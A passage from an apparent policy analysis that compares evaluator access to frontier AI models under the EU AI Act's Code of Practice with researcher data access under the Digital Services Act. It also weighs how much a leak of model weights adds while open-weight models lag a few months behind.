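A sensible reading of the regulation would distinguish records of a test's content from records of the connection. The provider could record that an evaluator logged in at 10:00, ran approved software and transferred 2 gigabytes, without recording any questions. These records would reveal an attempt to copy the weights but give the provider little help in adapting the model to the test. The regulation's wording is broad enough to cover even such basic records, but switching them off would rarely be necessary.

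### How EU law treats the same objection from social media companies

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives independent researchers a right to data from the largest platforms and search engines. Those companies can object that access endangers their security or trade secrets, and the law has a procedure for testing the objection.

Researchers apply to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify and then asks the platform for the data. Under Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can meet the security requirements. The platform has 15 days to object that access would create "significant vulnerabilities" in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. If it objects, it must propose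 another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how to judge the objection. The regulator considers whether the platform has substantiated the vulnerabilities, how likely and severe the harm is, and how well the conditions of access reduce it. These factors correspond closely to the first three premises of the security argument, but the platform has to support them with evidence and the regulator judges whether they are true. Under the regulation, commercial considerations should also lead to a change in the means of access, not to an automatic refusal.

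| | Measure 3.5 of the Code | Article 92 of the AI Act | Article 40 of the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Assessors the provider admits | The Commission and its experts | Researchers a regulator has vetted |
| What the provider can do about security | Set criteria, numbers and security measures | Comment on the experts | Object and propose an alternative |
| Who decides | The provider, at first | The Commission | The national regulator |
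| Records of access | No specific rule | The Commission may have them switched off if necessary | The operator of a secure environment must keep them |

The DSA also suggests a solution to the dispute over logs. If a regulator requires researchers to use a secure environment, the environment's operator, which can be a third party, must keep logs of who had access. A neutral host for AI evaluations could likewise keep full records and open them only after an incident. The provider would then have evidence of any misuse without seeing the test questions beforehand.

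The DSA's procedure has been slow so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. The application portal had opened almost seven months earlier.

Security requirements can keep out honest researchers even when a regulator makes the decision. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team's application for TikTok data, which the Irish regulator rejected on 19 February 2026 on five of seven counts. One reason was that the team hadn't sufficiently proved that it met the security and confidentiality requirements, although two of its members had taken part in a pilot on the procedure. The rejection may have been correct, but it suggests that applicants need clear examples of what counts as proof.

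The comparison between data and models is limited because a dataset about advertising can violate people's privacy or reveal a trade secret, while a helpful-only model can write malware. A regulator who applied the DSA's test to such a model would need technical expertise and should sometimes require stricter conditions. The requirement that a provider substantiate its objection and offer an alternative would still work.

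### How much a leak adds when open models are close behind

A stolen closed model is most useful to an attacker who can't download something equally capable. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

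Suppose someone steals the weights of a leading closed model two months after its release. If the gaps between closed and downloadable models stay the same, a downloadable model will match the stolen model's general ability about a month after the theft and its hacking ability four to five months after the theft. From then on, the theft adds much less to what attackers can do, because they can download the other model and train away its refusals. If the thief steals an assessor's account instead, the added risk normally ends when the provider closes the account, except for any dangerous answers the thief has saved.

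A few months can still matter a great deal. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos to give defenders time to fix their software, and a leak during that time could defeat the purpose. The gaps are also averages over benchmarks, so a downloadable model might match a closed one on most tests but remain far behind on the dangerous skill an attacker wants. For instance, its developer may have removed dangerous biological material from the training data. The comparison also doesn't cover models that providers haven't released, whose theft could give an attacker a longer lead.

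Commitment 6 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. At the pace open models are currently catching up, a closed model could become exempt about three months after release based on general ability, or after six to seven months based on hacking ability. Once the exemption applies, the provider can no longer cite its security duties under the Code as a reason to refuse an assessor, although it may still have trade secrets to protect.

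The short lead also makes slow procedures a problem. A decision on a dispute under the DSA can take 30 days, and requesting, arranging and completing mediation can add up to 65 working days. The total is about four months, longer than the best closed models' general lead over open ones. If an assessor had to wait that long for access to an AI model, the results might come too late to warn anyone before similar abilities were freely available.

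A provider could instead start with strict conditions and relax them as downloadable models catch up. In the first months after release, assessors might test the helpful-only version for hacking ability on the provider's premises. Once a downloadable model had similar hacking ability, they could use an API from their own offices. The provider should keep the stricter conditions for biological weapons tests until a comparison with downloadable models on that specific ability showed that the conditions no longer made a difference.
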